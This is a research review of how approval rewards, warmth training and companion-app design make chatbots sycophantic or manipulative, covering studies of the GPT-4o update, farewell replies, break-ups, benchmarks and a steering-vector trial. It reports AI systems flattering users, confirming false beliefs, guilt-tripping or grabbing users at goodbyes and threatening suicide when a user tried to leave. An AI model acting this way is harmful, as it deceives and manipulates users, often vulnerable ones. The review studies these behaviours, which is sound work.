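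Paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about them and can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. This gives some protection to a company like Meta, which relies mainly on annotators. The protection is weaker when annotators chat with a character directly, as some of Meta's do, because they can then reveal something about themselves.

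### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different personas chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. One version of the training also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

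Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase came from a Qwen model writing social media posts. It won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was a Llama model on the same task, which also became more popular but had its share fall from 7.8% to 5.5%. Pleasing an audience doesn't always require dishonesty, and the effect may depend on which tactics a model already uses.

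El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. In 56% of 925 comparisons, participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. The persuasion Llama learned from simulated customers therefore also worked on people, although the test did not check whether the misleading descriptions were the more persuasive ones.

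### Do real users approve of replies that may harm them?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that real users sometimes give high ratings to conversations that could leave them worse off. The researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values.

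Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. It was also more common among users who showed a strong attachment to Claude. In some severe cases, Claude told people who believed they were being watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that people sent unchanged.

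Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average.

Ratings were lower when users could see the harm. Some people sent a message Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations showing that someone had acted against their values got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But people who had come to believe something false because of Claude still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A thumbs-up can therefore reflect a considered judgement only if the user has noticed what went wrong.

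This comparison can't show that the potentially harmful replies caused the higher ratings. People choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if users had strongly disliked these replies, the ratings would probably have been lower.

Anthropic does not train Claude on thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-N selection to see which replies the preference model chose.

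Disempowering replies stayed about as common when the preference model chose from more candidates. The model therefore didn't show the bias toward these replies that the thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either, even when better replies were available. The judge that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect. The prompts were also artificial, so the test is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

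### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added users' approval to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, and released the update in April 2025 after a favourable A/B test. The resulting model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said the update combined the new thumbs-based reward with fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

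An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wants to quit their job tonight, and the main reward scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one. A new reward for approval gives the flattering reply 0.25 points more than the candid one, and a change to memory gives it another 0.1. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher, and reinforcement learning makes it more common. A company that tests each change separately could miss the combined effect.

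None of OpenAI's standard launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed this risk in GPT-4o and was researching emotional reliance. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The expert testers who felt something was off were mostly worried about the model's tone.

Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt as a stopgap, then restored the old version. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, to test for sycophancy each time, and to let volunteers try some models early.

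These measures mostly concern testing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI didn't say in its account whether it kept them. After finding that its thumbs-up model favoured flattery at the end of conversations, Meta kept such signals out of reinforcement learning.

Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from training might not eliminate sycophancy, which may have other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic after pretraining. An early study found that they were, but a later check of OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce the result. The paper also cites research in which 11 models sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side the user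 took. Datasets of human preferences rewarded this kind of behaviour.

### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a chatbot friendlier without using approval as a reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this to five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on the rewritten replies.

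The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings or situation, a mistaken belief, or both. For example, a user says they feel down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is.

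| What the user's message included | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. The effect of sadness is the most worrying for companion chatbots, because many people turn to them when they feel low. They may need accurate information about medication as much as comfort.

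Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking three of the models to be warm in the system prompt, instead of training them to be, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

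In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The researchers concluded that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, probably caused the warm models' extra mistakes.

They also note that the results would overstate the risk if people rarely combine an emotional disclosure, a false belief and a factual question in one message. On the other hand, the training conversations were much less intimate than those on a companion app.

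### Is warmth really to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They argued that the experiment needed neutral control models, trained on the original ChatGPT replies with the tone unchanged. They ran this comparison on three models with about 8 billion parameters each, using nearly 16,000 conversations. The table shows the average change across the three models on three of the question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

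| Question set | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

The neutral training did about as much damage as the warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

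This objection is serious but not conclusive. The neutral training lowered one model's score on school mathematics by 27 points, whereas the warm models in the Nature study kept their mathematics scores. Training that did so much general damage could have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. The models in the new study were also small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found signs that fine-tuning harms small models more. But Ibrahim and colleagues' cold control wasn't neutral either, since a direct style may itself improve accuracy. Neither team ran the most informative test, which would train the larger models on the original, warm and cold replies.

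The new study is also less informative about sycophancy. On its test, the three models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time before training, so training for warmth could not raise that rate much.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Training on uniformly warm replies from this set caused little loss on most factual tests, so a warm tone doesn't necessarily make a model less knowledgeable. But it did seem to reduce honesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered scores by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. Training with a tone suited to each task, such as firm when the user is wrong and warm when they need support, did better in all three, with changes of −8, +20 and −6 points. The experiment had no neutral control, but it suggests that uniform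 warmth, which is common in companion chatbot personas, can make a model less honest even when its knowledge is intact.

Both teams relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate warm replies. Reinforcement learning can keep pushing a model to be warmer than any example, and a reward for emotional resonance would do so. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model, with a reward for empathy and additional terms for length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but also worse at recalling facts, less honest about its beliefs and slightly more sycophantic. They ran this once on one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

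## Do companion apps manipulate users or hold on to them?

Researchers control the training in a laboratory, so they can show that a particular reward makes a chatbot manipulative. With companion apps, outsiders rarely know how the company trained the model or what hidden instructions it receives. But they can talk to the chatbot and record its replies when someone says goodbye, confides a problem or tries to end the relationship.

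### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. About 12% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, contained a farewell, as did 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Among the longest conversations, more than half did. So an app often gets a clear signal that an engaged user is about to leave.

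The researchers then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation. They picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

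| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included it is 31%.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21% the chatbot implied that it would suffer if abandoned, in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question, and in 16% it hinted at something worth staying for. In 13% it described holding the user back, for example by grabbing their arm, and in 3% it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies combined several tactics.

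Some of these tactics are much more serious than others. A friend might well ask "You're leaving already?" kindly. Counting only replies in which the chatbot claimed to suffer or refused to let the user go lowers the rate for the five apps from 37% to at most 13%. That is still high after only four exchanges, when the app had learned almost nothing about the user.

### Do these replies work?

De Freitas and colleagues built a companion chatbot called Jessie on GPT-4. After chatting with Jessie for 15 minutes, 1,161 adults sent a farewell and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

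| Jessie's reply | Further messages from the user | Further time in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| It grabs the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| It demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| The user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

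The abstract describes the effect as an increase of up to 14 times. The ratio is large because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

Participants also rated how the reply made them feel. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. In 75%, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. Under the simplest labelling rule that Chai used in 2023, a manipulative reply would have counted as engaging even if the user answered only "I'm leaving now".

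The result for guilt may not apply to real companions, since participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier. They also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so staying longer didn't delay sleep or work that they wanted to leave for.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the goodbye exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grabbed arm and 70 after the claim to need the user. It was 43 after "one more thing", even though people rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one.

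A company that watches cancellations and complaints therefore has a reason to remove the crudest replies but not the most effective one. Whether "one more thing" is manipulation depends partly on what follows. The reply is a trick if the character has nothing to say, but it resembles the end of a chapter if there is a real plot twist to share. The experiments measured delays of a minute or two, so they do not show that such replies bring people back the next day.

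### Trying to break up

People in long relationships with a companion can describe what a five-message test misses. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25. Six of the relationships had ended. The interviews lasted about an hour, and afterward 13 participants shared screenshots of moments such as a bedtime conversation or something they had done with the companion.

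The researchers looked for recurring themes and grouped what they found under three headings.

| Heading | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing intimacy | Escalating the relationship, always taking the user's side, blurring fantasy and real life | A companion recommended a restaurant near where the user was travelling and claimed to have eaten there |
| Fostering co-dependency | Asking for care, promising to be always available, following every answer with another question | A user complained about studying, and the companion worried that he would stop talking to it |
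| Violating boundaries | Possessiveness and threats, unwanted sexual content, picking fights | A companion blocked the user after arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages |

Chen and Hiniker call these relationship-based deceptive patterns. They define them as interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. The last example fits the definition best, because the user had to pay to reconcile. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a similar appeal, in which a chatbot invoked "the love that we shared".

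In the most alarming case, a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI was dating a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. She didn't know the book, and at first he seemed a gentleman. Later he insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the experience frightened her, and she is still afraid to try another AI relationship.

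Participants also valued some of the behaviour in the table, and a deceptive pattern can comfort even a user who recognises it. The traveller knew that her companion had invented the restaurant visit, but said she no longer felt lonely at that moment. Another participant, who is autistic, paid $40 for a companion that also claimed to be autistic, and thought it was worth the money because it helped his mental health.

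The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had only 16 volunteers, recruited partly because they had written about their relationships online. Participants also chose which screenshots to share. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies designed the companions to hold on to people, but they observed the companions' behaviour, not the design decisions. Six participants had dated a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, rather than a character on a dedicated app. ChatGPT was the companion that expressed worry about being dropped by a busy student.

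Some of the ways companion apps hold on to users are separate from what the character says, so retraining the language model would not change them. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues opened accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, bought subscriptions, and recorded every screen. They counted 87 cases in which the apps misled users or hid information from them. On HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games, and sent unprompted messages that appeared to come from other people.

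### Inferring habits from 47,000 turns

Chu and colleagues studied how chatbots respond whenever a user is vulnerable, not just during goodbyes and break-ups. They used inverse reinforcement learning to find the reward that would best explain each chatbot's replies.

They began by defining five states for the user's latest message: distress with an outside trigger, internal distress, seeking help, expressing a significant belief, and none of these. The chatbot's reply could be one of seven types:

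- setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere
- relational care, such as warmth and closeness
- practical support, such as advice
- a follow-up question
- validation of the user's feelings
- agreement with the user's belief
- anything else, such as small talk

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled every turn. On a test sample, it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. But it missed about two-thirds of the replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere, so the true rate of such replies is higher than the audit's figure.

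The next step treats each conversation as a series of states $s$ and responses $a$. From the transcripts, the researchers estimated how likely each response was to lead to each next state. They then searched for rewards $R(s,a)$ under which a chatbot that usually, but not always, prefers the more rewarding response would behave like the real one. Its probability of giving response $a$ in state $s$ is

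$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the response: its own reward plus the value of what is likely to come next. If a follow-up question has a value one point higher than advice, the chatbot is 2.7 times as likely to ask the question. Finally, the researchers repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the conversations to see how stable the results were.

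When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical support 30 percentage points more often than Replika and 25 points more often than Character.AI. Replika asked follow-up questions 22 points more often than Character.AI, whose replies were spread across many types. When users asked for help, all three mostly gave practical support.

On conversations set aside for testing, inferring rewards predicted replies about as well overall as counting how often the chatbot gave each type of reply in each state. Inferring rewards helped mainly where data were scarce. A model that also took the chatbot's previous reply into account predicted better than either. The results are therefore best read as a record of each chatbot's habits.

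The conversations also came from different settings. Character.AI and Replika users donated theirs, while 110 study participants talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, so some of the differences may reflect who took part and what they talked about. After filtering, only 98 Character.AI conversations and 47 Replika conversations remained, and a few very long Replika chats supplied most of the turns. The researchers had also removed role-play unrelated to the user's real identity, which is a large part of what people do on Character.AI.

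### Fewer questions over four weeks

Only the GPT-4.1 study followed the same people over time. The chatbot's rate of follow-up questions fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users expressed internal distress and by 6.5 points when the distress had an outside trigger, or about 25 and 20 points over the four weeks. For internal distress, the combined rate of setting boundaries, referring users elsewhere and challenging what they had said rose by nearly 4 points a week. Challenges accounted for only 8% of that rise.

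The mix of user states stayed about the same from week to week, so a change in how often people were distressed doesn't explain the decline. But people may have explained themselves more fully as they got to know the chatbot. The chatbot also had access to earlier sessions, and its replies may have included fewer questions because those sessions already contained the answers.

Chu and colleagues see the decline in GPT-4.1's follow-up questions as a gradual withdrawal from distressed users, because good questions can help someone work through a problem instead of dwelling on it. Chen and Hiniker, however, count constant follow-up questions as coaxing. "What did the doctor say?" and "Do you want to stay and let me sweet-talk you?" are both follow-up questions, so we can't tell from a count of question marks whether GPT-4.1 was becoming less supportive or less clingy.

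The chatbots' behavior also differed between groups of users, though the researchers treat these differences as exploratory because some groups were very small. GPT-4.1 asked people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness fewer questions when their distress had an outside trigger. Replika asked such people more questions about internal distress and agreed less with their beliefs. Neither pattern suggests that a chatbot simply does more to hold on to vulnerable users.

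### Testing models directly

Benchmarks give every model similar messages, so differences between users don't affect the comparison. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 single messages based on how Reddit users describe their AI companions. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who grow more attached over up to 12 turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real messages to ChatGPT in the WildChat collection.

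| Benchmark | What counts against a model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | Flattery or agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, encouraging isolation | All four models reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries |
| CoMPASS | Accepting or encouraging the user's belief that it is a person, their attachment or their dependence, scored from 0 to 3 | From 0.14 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.99 (an older fast version of Grok) |
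| EUDAIMONIA | Breaking any of nine rules, such as inventing a personal life, hiding that it is an AI, or replacing human relationships | From 13.8% of checks (Grok-4.7) to 67.3% (Grok-3) |

A single reply can both encourage a user's bond with a chatbot and set a boundary. In one INTIMA message, the user thanks the chatbot for being the only one who truly understands them. Claude replied that this meant a lot to it, then suggested nurturing human relationships.

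In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 played four users: a computer science student, a married woman who writes fiction, a lawyer and a widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request. In some conversations the user then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, declared affection for it or handed decisions over to it. In others the user did all three, or none as a control. When the user did all three, six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, reinforced the relationship significantly more than in the control condition. In one conversation about dependence, Grok told the user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

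Singh and colleagues had two language models score every reply, and the results give reason for caution about such judges. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the best possible score, zero, to 52% of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave it to only 9%. They ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but the worst model's average was seven times the best model's by Claude's scores and only 2.4 times by GPT-5.2's. In 7 of 24 planned comparisons, their scores differed on whether pressure from the user made the model's behaviour better or worse. No human scored the replies, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any difference. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, also ranked the Claude models best, which eases the concern that the Claude judge was biased towards them.

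INTIMA originally used one judge and one reply per message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) later applied INTIMA's categories with three judges, and all three disagreed in only about 1.6% of cases. EUDAIMONIA's main judge was Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking of models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged instead, and Huang and colleagues also checked the judge against human annotators.

EUDAIMONIA's percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often models misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers picked or rewrote messages that had led older models to break the rules. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models failed around 60%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference.

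The researchers tested models on 229 longer conversations that they kept private. Every model they could compare had a higher failure rate on these conversations, counting any with at least one failure, than on opening messages. Grok-4.7 still did best. The test used recorded user messages, so the user couldn't respond to what the tested model had just written. CoMPASS includes this back-and-forth, but its user is simulated and instructed to keep pushing.

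Grok does badly on CoMPASS and well on EUDAIMONIA mainly because the versions differ. CoMPASS tested models that were freely available in April 2026, whereas Grok-4.7 came out in September. On EUDAIMONIA, Grok went from the highest violation rate to the lowest in 19 months, so a company can change this behaviour quickly. But the improvement was uneven across the industry. The rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI was 16 percentage points higher than the previous version's.

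All three benchmarks tested general models, not companion apps. Many companions would fail EUDAIMONIA by design, because users want a character with feelings and a life story. Huang and colleagues accept that an informed adult may ask for role-play. CoMPASS tests only how a model reacts to a user's attachment, not whether it would start a romance or a quarrel, as some companions in the break-up study did.

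### Where does the clinging come from?

A chatbot could learn to plead at goodbyes from a company's reward, as in the farewell example with invented numbers. The pleading could also come from a system prompt instruction to keep the conversation going, a jealous character written by a user, or the way abandoned lovers speak in the fiction it was trained on. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish the cause.

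The differences between apps don't establish whether training for engagement causes manipulation. Chai has the best-documented engagement reward, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that manipulated users at all. Talkie fits the reward explanation better. Its maker, MiniMax, counts a reply of pure narration with no hook as a mistake, and 57% of Talkie's farewells were manipulative. But both companies may have trained on something else at the time of the audit, and the apps also differ in their characters, prompts and underlying models. Flourish had no manipulative farewells, so a companion can say goodbye without manipulation, but for the same reasons we can't tell whether its reward explains this.

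The suicide threat on Character.AI looks most like a result of the persona the model was playing, since the character came from a book and had a mental illness. The company still chose to let a model play such a character without stopping the threat.

The benchmarks provide some evidence that training matters. Singh and colleagues found that large and small models from one company behaved more like each other than like models of similar size from other companies. They conclude that post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text, probably shapes how the model handles attachment. This is plausible and consistent with the laboratory results on approval and warmth. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards, because post-training also includes example conversations and safety training, and companies use different text for pretraining.

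A company could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and sending the same farewells to each version.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | Train two copies of the model, one with the engagement reward and one without, and give both the same prompt and character | Only the copy trained for engagement becomes clingier |
| System prompt | Keep the model and character, and replace the hidden instructions with neutral ones | Clinging drops immediately |
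| User-written persona | Keep the model and prompt, and swap a jealous character for a secure one | Only the jealous character clings |
| Imitation of fiction | Test the model before any reward training, then retrain it with fewer stories about possessive lovers | Clinging is already present, and falls with the change in stories |

Comparing two copies of a chatbot that differ only in the engagement reward would isolate that reward's effect. A comparison before and after all the reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough, because the training usually mixes several rewards. De Freitas and colleagues' procedure would measure the effect well, and 200 farewells per version would be plenty to detect a difference as large as the one between Replika and Chai.

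Outsiders can do part of this by writing a secure and a jealous character on the same app and comparing their goodbyes, or by running the same test before and after a new model is released. They can also run an open-weight model with different system prompts. Hidden prompts on commercial apps are harder to study. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) notes that companies train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, so a business that deploys a chatbot can direct it against its own customers. The paper introduces 15 models for testing whether an auditor can detect this from the conversation alone.

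The causes can also combine. Fiction or a jealous persona may lead the model to plead occasionally, and an engagement reward may then make it plead more often. Testing each cause separately would miss this, so the company would also need to test the jealous and secure characters on both copies of the model. If the reward made only the jealous character clingier, screening characters might be enough, but if it made both clingier, the company would have to change the reward.

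## Does a more relationship-seeking model make users more attached?

Companies rarely let outsiders compare copies of a chatbot that differ in a single trait, so researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere made their own and gave them to about 2,000 people for a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call the trait relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences it has never had, gradually confides in the user and shows an interest in them. The researchers tested whether this trait makes people more attached, but they didn't use an engagement reward to produce it.

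### Steering a model

As a language model processes a conversation, each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer shifts the model's replies in a particular direction without changing the model's weights.

To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained the vector $v$ with a variant of DPO:

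$$\min_{v}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \log\frac{\pi(r_T \mid h + dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid h)} - d\beta \log\frac{\pi(r_O \mid h + dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid h)}\right)\right]$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer, $r_T$ is the relationship-seeking reply, $r_O$ is the relationship-avoiding one, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a reply. During training, $d$ is randomly set to 1 or −1. When it is 1, the loss falls if adding the vector makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely. When it is −1, the loss falls if subtracting the vector does the opposite. The same vector can therefore make the model more relationship-seeking when added and less so when subtracted.

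The researchers add $\lambda v$ to the activations, so $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves normally, at 1 it is strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. They steered Llama-3.1-70B, an open Meta model, at layer 31. In a test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as $\lambda$ rose, and it stayed coherent.

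The study steered its models instead of using a system prompt, which would have been simpler, because users can persuade a chatbot to depart from its prompt. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points.

Besides changing warmth, the vector raised scores on a sycophancy test from 37% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda = 1.5$. The trial only used values between −1 and 1, but some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking may come from the chatbot agreeing more with users.

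### A month of conversations

The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomised whether the conversations covered emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session and answered questions again a month later.

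The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
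| Relying on it or wishing to consult it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

A more relationship-seeking model does make people more attached, at least by their own account. Most of the effects are modest, and part of each comes from making the comparison chatbot colder than an ordinary model. On average, people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. Memory, which companion apps advertise heavily, had a much smaller effect than the steering, although participants clearly noticed it.

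The one behavioural test of attachment gave weaker support. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four percent did so, and they also reported much more sadness at the end of the week's conversations. But the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

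### The most attractive dose

Participants found the chatbot most engaging and likeable at about $\lambda = 0.5$, and less so at $\lambda = 1$. Sadness at parting, the wish for future companionship and the sense of having a friend followed a similar curve. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that is almost human. For example, someone who enjoys a chatbot's jokes may still be put off when it mentions a childhood it never had.

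Commercial models were already approaching the peak. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like the researchers' own model at a dose of 0.28. Most of the 100 models were general assistants, and a companion app might deliberately go further.

The peak in appeal comes from British adults who were paid to talk to an unnamed assistant. People who choose a vampire boyfriend on a character app have asked for simulated emotion and a life story, so the most appealing level of relationship-seeking could well be higher for them.

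### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but gamblers may keep wanting to play after they stop enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of a similar split in chatbot users.

People's liking for relationship-seeking chatbots faded over time. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as the relationship-seeking chatbots became slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones slightly more so. Feelings of connection and of being understood also declined, and they declined faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

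Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and a little faster in those with warmer chatbots. Over the month, it rose less than 4 points more with the warmest chatbot than with the coldest. Most of the increase came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Sadness that something is ending is also not quite the same as wanting more of it. The higher intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting more, and it did not appear in people who had only one session.

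The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% of participants whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signals of dependency. Relationship-seeking raised the odds of this pattern by 28%, or one extra person for every 23 exposed. The difference was one extra person for every 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

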